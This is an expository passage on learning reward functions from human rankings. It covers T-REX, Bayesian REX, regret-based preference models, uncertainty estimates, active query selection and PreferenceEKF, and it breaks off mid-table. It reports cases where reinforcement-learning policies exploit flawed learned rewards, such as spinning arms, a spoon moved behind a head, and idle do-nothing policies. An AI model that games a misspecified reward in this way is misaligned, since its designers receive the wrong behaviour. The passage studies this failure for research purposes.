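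T-REX's time-order rule can remove this advantage. Under this rule, the segment from the higher-ranked run never starts earlier than the other segment, so a reward that increases with elapsed time would fit almost every pair for any ranking of the 12 runs, even a random one. If any feature tracks time, high accuracy on these pairs is therefore weak evidence that the reward reflects the judge's preferences.

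### Fewer questions when there are few features

If a linear reward with few features describes the judge's preferences, obtaining the ranking takes fewer answers. For 12 trajectories, the minimum number of answers needed in the worst case falls from 29 to 12 with three features, and to 8 with two.

*Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) shows how to get close to such minimums. In its main model, the items have known positions in d-dimensional space, and a judge ranks them by distance from an ideal point. The number of possible orders of n items grows roughly as n²ᵈ, so finding the right one takes at least about 2d·log₂(n) answers. The algorithm adds the items one at a time, and the judge compares a pair only if the positions and earlier answers don't already determine its order. If all possible orders are equally likely, the average number of comparisons is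 at most a constant times d·log₂(n).

In simulations of 100 items with random positions in one to 100 dimensions, the program never needed more than twice the theoretical minimum number of answers. A program that chose pairs at random would usually need nearly all of them to determine the order. For 12 items in two dimensions, a random half of the 66 pairs would determine the order at most about a quarter of the time.

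Real judgements fit the model less well. Jamieson and Nowak took people's similarity ratings of 100 audio signals, placed the signals in a three-dimensional space, and ranked them by similarity to each signal in turn. The program queried 18.5% of the pairs on average, and its rankings disagreed with the human judgements on 29% of pairs. Rankings taken directly from the positions, which had been fitted to all the ratings, still disagreed on 21%, so most of the error came from the model rather than from skipping questions.

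The program saves questions by skipping those whose answers the model already predicts. But a designer would discover a missing feature through a surprising answer to such a question, so it is worth asking some of them anyway.

### Rewards that produce the same comparisons

Even if a perfect judge ranked every possible trajectory, more than one reward would fit the ranking. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) calls a reward partially identifiable when several rewards remain compatible with even an unlimited amount of data. Whether this is a problem depends on what the reward is for. For training a policy, the ambiguity is harmless as long as every compatible reward has the same best policies.

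Multiplying the reward by a positive number is harmless in this sense, since neither the ranking nor the best policy changes.

Adding a constant to the reward at every step raises a trajectory's return by the constant times the number of steps. This has no effect on comparisons between trajectories of equal length, but it can change the best policy if the agent's behaviour affects how long a run lasts. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give the example of a grid in which an agent receives −1 for each step until it reaches a goal. Adding 2 to each step's reward changes the −1 to +1, and the best policy is then to avoid the goal for ever. Knox and colleagues report that learning from comparisons between segments of equal length failed catastrophically in tasks of this kind unless they added a correction.

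The time feature in the walking example is such a constant, since it adds the same amount for every moment the robot stays upright. The four whole runs differ in length, so their ranking provides some information about its weight. Cutting runs into segments can add information, but it can also remove it. If a program cut these runs into segments of equal length that all ended before the fall, every segment would have the same total for time, and the weight on time could take any value.

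A less obvious change is potential-based shaping. It assigns a number h(s) to every state and adds h(s′) − h(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′. Over a trajectory, the intermediate terms cancel, so the return changes only by h of the last state minus h of the first. If every run starts from states with the same h and ends in a state where h is zero, every return changes by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. With a discount factor γ, the added term is γ·h(s′) − h(s). Earlier work that Skalse and colleagues cite showed that shaping never changes which policies are best.

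For example, one reward function could reward the robot for each metre as it walks, and another could reward it for the full distance at the end of the run. Both give the same return, although their rewards at individual steps are very different. A reward that is linear in the features of single states can express this kind of change only if the features include the necessary information, such as the distance gained since the previous step.

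| Change to the reward | Ranking of whole runs | Comparisons of equal-length segments | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply by a positive number | Same | Same | Same |
| Add a constant at every step | Can change if lengths differ | Same | Can change if behaviour affects length |
| Shaping, with equal h at the start and zero at the end | Same | Can change | Same |

### Why an order may not determine the best gamble

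A complete and correct ranking of outcomes can also fail to determine the best policy when chance is involved. Knox and colleagues describe an agent that chooses between a safe action with a reward of 0 and a risky one with equal chances of winning a prize and losing 10. For any positive prize, winning ranks above safety and safety above losing, but the risky action is worth taking if the prize is 11 and not if it is 9.

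Wang, Liu and Jin, in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, prove the same point for judges who always choose the item with the higher return. The best policy can be impossible to determine from their answers. Inconsistent judges can be more informative. If a judge follows the Bradley–Terry model and prefers one trajectory to another 73% of the time, the difference in returns must be about 1. Wang and colleagues use this idea in a method that has a judge compare a trajectory with a fixed reference many times, then converts the average answer into a reward. The method requires knowing the formula that connects returns to preferences, and they prove that without it the best policy can again be impossible to determine.

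A judge who ranks a set of runs once gives only one answer about each pair, so a program cannot measure such percentages. It has to infer the size of differences from runs that combine good and bad outcomes. If the agent could take the risky action twice in one run, the judge might see a run with one win and one loss. Ranking that run above a safe one would show that the prize is worth more than 10. In the walking example, the standing robot's place in the ranking similarly limited how much time could be worth relative to distance. In Knox and colleagues' example, each run ends after one action, so there are no mixed runs.

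### Whether people judge by return

All these arguments assume that people prefer the trajectory with the higher return. Knox and colleagues argue that people may instead judge by regret, which measures how far a segment falls short of the best possible behaviour. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a segment is

regret = V(first state) − (sum of rewards + V(last state)),

where V is the highest return an agent could achieve from a given state onwards. If every action in a segment is the best available, the regret is zero. Otherwise it is positive. The chance of preferring one segment to another then follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with regret, given a minus sign, in place of return.

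Suppose a robot is five steps from a goal and receives −1 per step, so V is −5. In one segment, it takes two steps towards the goal and ends up three steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. In another, it takes two steps away from the goal and ends up seven steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Both segments have a return of −2, so the usual model predicts that people are equally likely to prefer either. The regret model predicts that 98% will prefer the segment that moves towards the goal, which seems much more plausible.

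Knox and colleagues also compare two driving segments. In one, a car is speeding towards a wall but has not hit it when the segment ends. In the other, a car scrapes a wall while escaping a worse crash. The first segment has the higher return because the crash comes after the segment ends, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

The two models also treat luck differently. When the results of actions are uncertain, regret depends on the expected result of each action rather than the actual one. A person judging by regret would rate buying a lottery ticket poorly even if the ticket won. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, and that training or the wording of the question can influence which way they use.

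"Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions" proves that unlimited preferences based on regret always determine a reward with the same optimal policies as the true reward, even if the judge makes no random errors. Preferences based on return do not always do so, as the examples of the gamble and the constant show. In the paper's experiment, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk gave preferences for a delivery task on a grid, with +50 for reaching the destination, −50 for running into a sheep and smaller amounts for coins, roadblocks and road surfaces. The regret model predicted these preferences better than the return model and tended to lead to better policies.

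This is encouraging evidence from a single, fairly simple task. The regret model assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour, which Knox and colleagues acknowledge is less likely when the judges lack expertise. The model is also harder to fit because V depends on the reward, so the program must re-estimate how well an agent could do from each state every time it changes the weights. The loss is then no longer a simple function of the feature totals.

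The two models largely agree on whole runs. If actions have predictable results and all the runs start in the same state and continue to the end, the models make identical predictions, because V is the same at the start of every run and zero at the end. A ranking of such runs is therefore safer to interpret than a ranking of segments cut from the middle.

If people judge segments by regret but the program models their answers as judgements of return, the learned reward may still lead to good behaviour. In a task with predictable results, the program can fit such answers with a reward that is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one. This is the true reward with potential-based shaping, where h is V, so the best policy is the same. However, V depends on the layout of the task, so the learned reward may be wrong if the goal or the obstacles move. Comparisons between segments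 of equal length also cannot determine a constant added to the reward at every step. For the robot in the example, which receives −1 per step, a constant greater than 1 would outweigh the penalty for delay, and the best policy would be to avoid the goal.

### What the theory promises for many rankings

The most relevant guarantees come from Zhu and colleagues, whose analysis covers judges who follow the Plackett–Luce model and rewards that are linear in fixed features. They call a ranking of several items a K-wise comparison, where K is the number of items. Their main results limit the error in the learned weights after n such rankings. With k features, and leaving out factors that do not depend on n or k, the limit for a fit to split pairs is

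√((k + log(1/δ)) / n),

where δ is the probability that the limit fails. To halve it, a designer needs four times as many rankings. The error in question is the typical mistake in the predicted gap between two items from the same ranking. The limit therefore provides no information about directions that the ranked items do not cover, such as the weight on collisions when no drive has one.

Each ranking counts once towards n, however many pairs it contains. The proof relies on errors cancelling out as separately drawn rankings accumulate. The 66 pairs from one ranking of 12 runs are not independent, so their errors need not cancel out. With 64 features and one ranking, the square root in the bound is more than 8 before including the other factors. If the weights and the items' features have length at most 1, the error in a gap can never exceed 4, so a limit of 8 adds no information.

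A ranking of 12 runs contains more information than one comparison, but Zhu and colleagues' upper bounds on error do not improve as the ranking gets longer. For fits that use the whole ranking, the bound even grows with the square of the number of items. They think this is probably because their proof is loose, since with enough data these fits have smaller errors than fits that split the ranking into pairs.

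Small errors in the weights do not guarantee a good policy either. Zhu and colleagues show this with four options and true weights of (−1, 0.1, 0.9).

| Option | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

A judge compares options 1 and 2 many times, but compares options 2 and 3 only once. There is a 27% chance that the judge prefers option 2 to option 3, although option 2 is worse. If that happens, the best fit gives the first feature a positive weight, and the program is likely to choose option 1 or 2 instead of option 4, for a loss of at least 1. Further comparisons of options 1 and 2 don't correct the mistake, because both options have the same value for the first feature. The average loss stays above 0.1 however many of these comparisons the judge makes.

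Their solution is a pessimistic method. It finds all the weights that are reasonably consistent with the data and calculates the lowest return each policy could have under any of them, measured relative to a reference point. It then chooses the policy whose lowest return is highest. In the example, the single comparison leaves the first weight very uncertain, so options 1 and 2 could be very bad. Option 4 depends only on the second weight, which is well estimated from the many other comparisons. With this method, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n with high probability. In simulations with 10 to 500 comparisons, each repeated 100 times, the pessimistic method improved with more data and the ordinary one did not.

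Pessimism also helps in the walking example. Across all weights of length 1 that reproduce the four-run ranking, run 4's return exceeds run 1's by at least 1.4, while standing still can fall short of it by as much as 4.1. A pessimistic program that measures returns relative to run 1 would therefore choose run 4 over standing still, even though the best-fitting weights score them about equally. The longer walk with totals of (8, 12) beats run 1 by at least 2.1, so the program would prefer it to anything in the ranking. A pessimistic program can still improve on the ranked runs, as long as it improves in a direction that the ranking supports.

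With 64 features and 12 runs, the ranking constrains only 11 directions and leaves 53 open. Most new behaviour also changes features in some of those 53 directions, and each of these changes lowers the worst-case return. Zhu and colleagues therefore guarantee that the pessimistic policy does nearly as well as the best policy only when the ranked items cover the best policy's features. Otherwise, they guarantee only that it matches the policies that the data do cover.

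## Measuring what stays uncertain and choosing the next comparison

The pessimistic method of Zhu and colleagues scores each policy using the plausible weights under which it does worst. A Bayesian method gives every set of weights a probability, so a designer can calculate how well a policy does on average across the plausible rewards and how badly it might do. These probabilities also help the designer pick the comparison that would reduce the uncertainty most.

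### From one reward to a posterior

The posterior probability of a set of weights is proportional to its prior probability times the probability it gives to the observed ranking. In the walking example, where the features are distance and time survived, suppose the weights have length 1 and every direction is equally plausible before anyone sees the ranking of the four runs. With the pairwise Bradley–Terry likelihood, the posterior gives these returns for the best ranked run and two new ones:

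| Behaviour | Feature total | Average return | 5% value at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 4, the best ranked run | (5, 8) | 7.5 | 3.3 |
| Standing still | (0, 12) | 7.7 | −1.4 |
| A longer walk | (8, 12) | 11.5 | 5.2 |

The 5% value at risk is a cautious estimate of the return, since the posterior gives only a 5% probability that the true return is lower. Standing still has a slightly higher average than run 4 but a far lower value at risk, because the ranking does not rule out that time alone is worth nothing. The longer walk scores higher than run 4 on both measures.

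With two features, a program can check every direction on a fine grid. With 64 features, a grid with only ten values per weight would have 10⁶⁴ points, so the program has to sample from the posterior instead.

### Bayesian REX step by step

Brown and colleagues designed Bayesian REX, the 2020 successor to T-REX, to sample from the posterior quickly, even when the states are images.

1. Train the encoder, then freeze it.
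2. Run each ranked game through the encoder once and store its feature total.
3. Start with random weights and scale them to length 1.
4. Propose new weights by adding a little random noise to each of the current ones and rescaling to length 1.
5. Compare the posterior probabilities of the proposed and current weights. If the proposal is more probable, move to it. If not, move to it with a probability equal to the ratio of the two.
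6. Record the current weights, whether or not they changed, and return to step 4.

This procedure is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo. In the walking example, a chain at the best weights of length 1 would accept a move to (1, 0) with probability 0.42/0.71, or 59%. This is the ratio of their likelihoods, since their prior probabilities are equal. Over many steps, the chain visits each region of weights in proportion to its posterior probability.

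Freezing the encoder is what makes the steps cheap. Let m be the number of ranked runs, T the steps in each, k the number of features, N the number of samples, and |R| the cost of running the network on one state. If the whole network could change with each proposal, drawing the samples would cost on the order of

m·T·N·|R|.

With a frozen encoder and stored feature totals, the cost falls to

m·T·|R| + m·k·N.

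For 12 runs of 1,000 steps each and 100,000 samples, the first formula requires 1.2 billion passes through the network. The second requires 12,000 passes and about 77 million multiplications. Brown and colleagues generated 100,000 samples from 66 preferences in about five minutes on a laptop, without using its graphics processor. An older Bayesian approach, which learns from demonstrations, has to find the best policy for every proposed reward, so a single sample on an Atari game takes more than ten hours of training.

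Evaluating a policy under all the samples also takes little computation. The program plays 100 games with the policy, averages their feature totals to get Φ_π, and stacks the sampled weights as the rows of a matrix W. The product W·Φ_π lists the policy's expected return under every sample, and sorting the list gives the value at risk. In an environment with |S| states that is small enough for exact calculation, evaluating the policy separately under each reward would take about N·|S|³ operations. With a linear reward, it takes about |S|³ + N·k.

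*Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (Brown and Niekum, 2019), an earlier workshop version of the method, does not need a preference for every pair of runs. It represents a tie by including the pair in both orders, which favours weights that give the two runs similar returns.

### How many ranked runs a small problem needs

Brown and colleagues also tested the method on 100 random 36-cell grids with four yes-or-no features, where exact calculation is possible. Bayesian REX received correctly ranked random runs, while the older Bayesian method received the same number of optimal demonstrations. The numbers below are the average return lost compared with the best policy.

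| Runs supplied | Ranked random runs, Bayesian REX | Optimal runs, older method |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.779 | 0.044 |
| 5 | 0.421 | 0.033 |
| 10 | 0.019 | 0.020 |
| 20 | 0.006 | 0.009 |
| 30 | 0.006 | 0.006 |

With four features, one correct ranking of ten aimless runs was as useful as ten perfect demonstrations. The variety of the runs mattered as well as their number. When Brown and colleagues gave Bayesian REX only optimal runs, each ranked above randomly generated ones, the loss was still 0.034 with 30 demonstrations. Such preferences show that good behaviour is better than random behaviour, but they contain little information about the trade-offs between those extremes.

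### Testing the cautious estimate

Brown and colleagues compared the posterior with true scores on the Atari games. They trained a policy on the true score and saved it at four stages, labelled A (earliest) to D (latest). They also tested a policy that does nothing, which in some games survives for a very long time. In Breakout, for example, it never releases the ball. The last column gives the value at risk after they added runs to the ranking and sampled again.

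| Game | Policy | True score | Average return | 5% value at risk | After extra runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | A | 481 | 17.1 | 7.9 | |
| | D | 2,587 | 57.6 | 31.5 | |
| | Do nothing | 0 | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | |
| Breakout | A | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| | D | 41.2 | 13.9 | 6.2 | 17.1 |
| | Trained on the learned reward | 401 | 98.2 | −370.2 | 289.1 |
| | Do nothing | 0 | 41.2 | 1.0 | −13.5 |
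| Seaquest | A | 339 | 24.3 | 10.8 | −0.5 |
| | D | 888 | 55.8 | 25.3 | 1.5 |
| | Do nothing | 0 | 2,471.6 | 842.5 | −578.2 |

In Beam Rider, the cautious estimate worked as intended. Doing nothing had the highest average return but by far the lowest value at risk. The emulator stopped the game after 99,994 steps, so the average reward for doing nothing was only about 0.001 per step, a twelfth of policy A's. Over that many steps, even slight differences between samples in the reward for an idle state add up to a very large difference in returns.

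In Breakout, the estimate failed to flag the do-nothing policy, rating it slightly safer than policy A, and wrongly flagged a policy that truly scored 401, far above anything in the ranking. Brown and colleagues suggest that the second error arose because no ranked game had reached the upper layers of bricks, so the ranking could not rule out a reward for hitting only the lower ones. The low estimate was a reasonable response to unfamiliar behaviour, but a designer who relied on it would have rejected a much better policy.

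Two extra runs corrected both mistakes. The researchers ranked one run by the high-scoring policy above the original 12 and one run by the do-nothing policy below them. The policy that scored 401 then had the highest value at risk in the game, and the do-nothing policy had the lowest.

Seaquest had the most serious failure. The value at risk of doing nothing was more than 30 times that of policy D, so neither the average nor the cautious estimate revealed the problem. Doing nothing had about the same average reward per step as policy A, roughly 0.02, but lasted over 90 times as long. Adding one 3,000-step stretch of idleness at the bottom of the ranking corrected this. But the researchers already knew that the policy scored nothing. A designer without the true score would have needed some other reason to look at it, such as its extreme length.

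Length also distorted the estimates for games that one of the researchers played by hand. In Space Invaders, a game spent hiding behind a barrier without shooting had a value at risk of 39.0, higher than the 25.9 for a game in which the player shot aliens in only two columns and scored 315. When the researchers compared only the first 600 steps of each game, the three games with the highest scores from shooting aliens ranked highest.

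Value at risk can rank policies wrongly even when they are compared over equal lengths. In Beam Rider, over the first 2,000 steps, a policy trained on the learned reward scored 649, against 2,135 for one trained on the true score. Yet it had the better value at risk, 38.1 against 19.5. Training had pushed the policy towards whatever had high reward under the posterior, including behaviour it overvalued, so the posterior was an unreliable measure of the policy's quality.

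### What the posterior leaves out

The value at risk accounts for uncertainty about the weights on the frozen features, but not for errors in the features. In the earlier driving example, a safe drive and a drive one metre behind the next car had the same feature total, so they have the same value at risk, however many samples the program draws.

The method does better when a feature exists but never varied across the ranked runs. For example, if none of the ranked drives had a collision, a best fit with a limit on the weights ignores collisions, while the posterior includes positive and negative weights on them in roughly equal numbers. These weights cancel out in the average, but the negative ones lower the value at risk of any policy that crashes.

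Brown and colleagues state that their bounds also depend on accurate preferences and on a chain that explores the posterior quickly. The second condition is hard to meet. In every game but Seaquest, they proposed new weights by adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 to each weight. Even if the chain accepted every proposal, its correlation with its starting point would take about 1,300 steps to fall to 37%. At that rate, their 200,000 steps would be equivalent to roughly 80 independent samples in any direction that the ranking does not constrain. The lowest 5% of 80 samples is only four, so the value at risk could change noticeably between runs.

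Brown and colleagues' prior excludes any weights that give the worst-ranked game a negative return. They argue that this only shifts the returns and doesn't affect the likelihood of the ranking. However, adding a constant to the reward at every step changes the comparisons between games of different lengths. The prior may also favour weights that reward the agent simply for staying alive, which the do-nothing policy exploits.

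### Ensembles and dropout

An ensemble is one of two common ways to estimate uncertainty without sampling from a posterior. It uses several networks, each with its own random starting point and selection of the training data. The networks should agree where the ranking determines the reward, so disagreement suggests uncertainty. Brown and colleagues trained an ensemble of five T-REX networks.

Dropout switches off random parts of a single network during training. To measure uncertainty, a program repeats the prediction with different parts switched off. Brown and colleagues used 50 random patterns, each removing about half of the weights in the last layer.

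They used all three methods to calculate the 5% value at risk of policy A and of doing nothing. In every game, policy A had the higher true score.

| Game | Bayesian REX: A / nothing | Ensemble: A / nothing | Dropout: A / nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 7.9 / −1,557 | −120 / −5,644 | −1.5 / −3,386 |
| Breakout | 0.5 / 1.0 | −506 / −95,987 | 5.2 / 3,912 |
| Enduro | 48 / −32 | −138 / −3,876 | 398 / 850 |
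| Seaquest | 10.8 / 843 | −321 / −28,210 | 50 / 10,479 |
| Space Invaders | 20.6 / 3.8 | −137 / −312 | 0.8 / −8.6 |

The numbers are on different scales, so only the order within each pair is comparable. The ensemble was the most reliable on this test. It ranked doing nothing below policy A in all five games, while Bayesian REX did so in three and dropout in two.

However, the ensemble underrated good policies. In Beam Rider and Breakout, it gave policy D a much lower value at risk than policy A, even though D was much better. In Breakout, it ranked all four saved policies in reverse order. Bayesian REX ranked the four correctly in Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro and Space Invaders. Its only failure in Seaquest was not separating the two best policies, whose true scores were almost the same. A designer who only wanted to reject idle policies might prefer the ensemble, but it would be a poor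 way to choose the best of the rest.

The comparison is not entirely fair. Bayesian REX averages the feature totals of 100 games before calculating the value at risk, so the result reflects only uncertainty about the reward. For the other two methods, Brown and colleagues took the percentile across individual games, so the result also includes chance variation between games. In Breakout, the idle games also lasted 7,000 steps in the Bayesian REX test and 99,994 in the tests of the other two methods.

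Policies trained on the three kinds of reward also scored differently. The ensemble's policy scored slightly higher than the better Bayesian REX policy in Beam Rider and Space Invaders, and dropout's policy scored highest in Beam Rider, with 7,243. The ensemble and dropout policies both scored zero in Seaquest, where Bayesian REX scored 735.

Brown and colleagues, drawing on earlier theoretical work, point out a more basic weakness of dropout, which is that its variation does not necessarily measure how much the ranking leaves unknown. A posterior narrows with more comparisons, but the variation from dropout need not shrink even with unlimited data, because the designer fixes the share of weights to remove.

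### Choosing the next comparison

Ranking a run from the do-nothing policy was useful because the posterior had been badly wrong about it. Brown and colleagues chose that run by hand. Active learning automates the choice of comparison by using the posterior to predict how much each possible answer would reveal about the reward.

Sadigh and colleagues proposed an early method for linear rewards, volume removal. When the judge answers, the program multiplies the probability of each set of weights by the probability which those weights gave to that answer. The total probability before rescaling falls, and the amount lost is the volume removed. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, write the rule for trajectories A and B as follows: choose the pair with the largest value of

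min(E[1 − P(A preferred)], E[1 − P(B preferred)]),

where E is the average over the posterior. The minimum means that the question must remove a lot whichever answer the judge gives, so the rule favours pairs for which both answers are about equally likely.

However, two answers can be equally likely simply because the trajectories are nearly identical. In the paper on their software library APReL, Bıyık and colleagues explain that volume removal often leads to such questions. If a judge compares a trajectory with an exact copy of itself, each answer has a probability of one half under every set of weights. Volume removal gives this question the highest possible value, although neither answer contains any information about the weights.

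Later work by Bıyık with other colleagues solved this problem by maximising information gain. Entropy measures uncertainty about an answer in bits. If one answer has probability p, the entropy is

H(p) = −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p),

which is 1 when p is one half and 0 when the answer is certain. The information gain of a question is then

H(average of p) − average of H(p),

with both averages taken over the posterior. The first term measures how uncertain the answer is overall. The second measures how uncertain it would still be if the program knew the weights. The difference is large only if different plausible weights confidently predict different answers.

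The walking example shows how the two rules differ. Suppose the program can ask the judge to compare run 4 with one of three other runs. Under the posterior described earlier, the possible questions have these values:

| Run 4 compared with | Chance that run 4 wins | Volume removed | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The longer walk, (8, 12) | 3% | 0.03 | 0.04 bits |
| Standing still, (0, 12) | 48% | 0.48 | 0.62 bits |
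| An exact copy of run 4 | 50% | 0.50 | 0 bits |

Volume removal selects the useless copy by a small margin, while information gain selects standing still. If the judge prefers run 4 to standing still, the average return of standing still falls from 7.7 to 4.4, while run 4's falls only from 7.5 to 7.2. One well-chosen comparison settles a question that the original ranking of four runs left almost completely open.

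Information gain is computed from the features, so it misses any difference they don't capture. The expected information gain from comparing the safe drive with the drive one metre behind the next car is zero, so the program will never choose that pair. As with Jamieson and Nowak's algorithm, it is worth asking about a few pairs that the program would skip, especially those that look different to a person but have similar features.

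### Other ways to select questions

APReL implements several further rules. One finds two plausible reward functions that disagree strongly, then asks for a comparison between the best trajectory for each. Another selects pairs by regret, which is how much the agent would lose by optimising one reward if the other were correct. A third, Thompson sampling, draws rewards at random from the posterior with the aim of finding the best trajectory quickly. Bıyık and colleagues note that the regret and Thompson sampling rules need less data when the goal is good behaviour, because they can leave uncertain any weight that doesn't affect the best trajectory.

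All the rules in APReL optimize only the next question, because finding the best sequence of questions is computationally intractable. Choosing even one question may take a noticeable time, so the library can prepare several at once. The highest-valued questions are usually almost the same, so the first answer makes the others redundant. The library therefore keeps a larger set of promising questions, then selects a varied batch from it. One method repeatedly finds the two most similar questions and discards the less informative one. A batch requires more answers in total than choosing each question after the previous answer, but the judge spends less time waiting.

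Demonstrations can supply a rough posterior before the first question. In Palan and colleagues' method, a person first controls the robot to demonstrate the task, and the program assigns higher probability to weights that give the demonstration a high reward. The person then ranks the demonstration alongside two trajectories that the program generates. If they prefer one of the new trajectories, it replaces the demonstration in the next question. Each comparison therefore includes at least one sensible run, so the person never has to choose between two equally pointless ones.

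Fifteen people used this method to train a robot with a seven-jointed arm, which took each of them about half an hour. They rated this robot as better at learning what they wanted than one trained from demonstrations alone. In simulation, the method needed fewer questions than ordinary volume removal.

### PreferenceEKF: uncertainty beyond the last layer

Bayesian REX keeps the encoder fixed and models uncertainty only in the last layer. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) presents PreferenceEKF, which models some uncertainty about the whole network. A reward network with 17 inputs and two hidden layers of 64 units has 5,377 parameters, and a Gaussian posterior over all of them would need a covariance matrix with about 29 million entries. PreferenceEKF therefore restricts the parameters to a 200-dimensional subspace, which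 reduces the matrix to 40,000 entries.

To find this subspace, the program trains the network briefly on eight labelled pairs and saves copies of its parameters along the way. It then identifies the 200 directions that best describe how the copies differ. Every network it considers afterwards has parameters

θ = A·z + θ*,

where θ* is the end point of the short training, the columns of A are the 200 directions, and z is a list of 200 numbers. The program starts with a bell-shaped distribution over z, centred on zero.

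After each answer, an extended Kalman filter updates this distribution. The filter is a standard tool for tracking a hidden quantity from noisy measurements, in this case z from the judge's answers. It predicts each answer with the Bradley–Terry model, then moves its estimate of z in proportion to the difference between the predicted and actual answers.

Suppose the estimate of a single dimension z has a variance of 0.07, and raising z by 1 increases the gap between two returns by 4. If the model gives each answer a probability of one half, an answer moves the estimate by 0.25 and halves its variance under the noise setting that Zhou and Biyik use. If the model is already 98% sure, the estimate hardly changes when the judge agrees, and it moves by only 0.08 when the judge disagrees, even though such a surprising answer ought to be informative. This happens because the filter approximates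 the Bradley–Terry curve with a straight line, and the curve is nearly flat where the model is confident.

The filter needs only the latest answer, so the program never has to retrain on the earlier ones. To choose a question, it draws 100 networks from the distribution and calculates the information gain for pairs in a pool of 150,000.

Zhou and Biyik tested PreferenceEKF on 12 simulated tasks, including walking robots, mazes and a hand that twirls a pen. A program answered 60 questions per task, with roughly 5% to 15% of the answers wrong. They compared PreferenceEKF with an ensemble, dropout, the Laplace approximation and last-layer sampling. The Laplace approximation fits a bell curve around the best single network, while last-layer sampling uses Markov chain Monte Carlo on the final layer, much like Bayesian REX. They measured how well each method predicted 3,000 other comparisons, averaged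 over the course of learning.

| Method | Gain from choosing questions actively instead of at random | PreferenceEKF's lead over the method |
|---|---|---|
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01, not significant | |
| Last-layer sampling | 0.03 | 0.01, not significant |
| Ensemble | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Dropout | −0.02, not significant | 0.25 |

PreferenceEKF made better predictions than three of the methods, but it did not reliably beat last-layer sampling. Active selection was the main reason for tracking uncertainty in this study, but it barely helped PreferenceEKF and helped the ensemble most. PreferenceEKF may have had less to gain because it predicted well even with random questions.

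PreferenceEKF's clearest advantage is speed. It took about 12 minutes with active questions, compared with nearly six hours for the Laplace approximation and 13 hours for last-layer sampling, and it was roughly five times as fast as the ensemble. The other methods had to reprocess all earlier answers after each new one. When Zhou and Biyik reduced this reprocessing to match PreferenceEKF's budget, last-layer sampling still learned well, though more slowly in real time. The ensemble, dropout and Laplace methods failed to learn.

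This speed matters less for a single ranking, which the program processes only once, than it would if a person were waiting for the next question.

Zhou and Biyik also checked calibration, meaning whether predictions made with 80% confidence are correct about 80% of the time. PreferenceEKF had the lowest calibration error of the five methods, but this test covered only one task with three random seeds. On a related measure that also rewards confident correct predictions, the ensemble with active questions did slightly better than PreferenceEKF.

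On preferences from crowd workers, none of the five methods predicted well, and active selection did no better than random questions for any of them. Zhou and Biyik think this is because their method assumes a single judge, while the workers wanted different things. A bell-shaped distribution has only one peak, so it cannot represent two groups with opposite preferences. Errors tied to particular features, such as those Li and colleagues studied, may also have contributed.

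PreferenceEKF is also sensitive to its noise settings. If the designer assumes the answers are more reliable than they are, the predictions improve for a few questions and then steadily worsen. If the designer assumes too much noise, the method hardly learns. Zhou and Biyik tried a range of values to find ones that worked. A designer with one short ranking has few comparisons to spare for such a search, and the settings determine the method's uncertainty estimates.

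## Testing the learned reward before training on it

A learned reward can predict almost every judgement correctly and still lead to terrible behaviour once training takes the policy beyond the states the judge ranked. A designer can look for mistakes in the reward before training the policy, but every available test misses some.

### Accurate predictions and bad behaviour

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this failure systematically in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They call it reward misidentification, which occurs when the learned reward predicts new comparisons well but a policy trained on it performs poorly under the true reward.

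Their main experiments used three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm touches a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, it scratches a spot on a person's arm. For each task, the researchers trained an expert policy on the true reward, then recorded 324 trajectories while replacing anywhere from none to all of the expert's actions with random ones. A program compared every pair of trajectories by true return, which gave 52,326 error-free comparisons. The researchers trained a neural network on these comparisons to learn a reward, then trained a new policy on that reward.

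The accuracies below are for 1,770 pairs from 60 other trajectories. In the last three columns, the first number is for the policy trained on the learned reward and the second is for one trained on the true reward.

| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | Learned return | True return | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 97% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
| Feeding | 98% | 277 / 124 | −27 / 129 | 60% / 99% |
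| Itch Scratching | 93% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47 / 248 | 1% / 97% |

The learned rewards gave the bad policies higher returns than the good ones, so policy training had worked and the rewards were wrong.

In Reacher, the arm folded up and spun very fast. The network correctly scored recorded runs with a folded arm below successful ones, but no recorded arm had spun that fast. In Feeding, the network rewarded a lower signed distance between the spoon and the mouth. In almost every recorded run, the spoon approached from the front, where a lower signed distance means a closer spoon. The trained robot kept lowering this distance by moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

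A network can represent that being closer to the mouth is better on both sides of it, but this one did not learn that. A linear reward would need the absolute distance as a feature to represent it.

### Distracting features, more data and larger networks

Eight of the 13 inputs in Reacher, including the joint angles and joint speeds, have no effect on the true reward. In the recorded runs, faster turning happened to go with slightly higher rewards, so the network learned a small bonus for speed. The policy accumulated that bonus into a large return by spinning. Removing the irrelevant inputs improved the policy drastically, and it did worse the more of them were left in. In Feeding, removing irrelevant inputs did not help because the main error involved a relevant feature.

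More comparisons raised accuracy on new pairs in every task below but did not reliably improve behaviour. The table gives the trained policy's true return and includes a fourth task, landing a spacecraft.

| Task | 780 pairs | 7,140 pairs | 52,326 pairs | Trained on the true reward |
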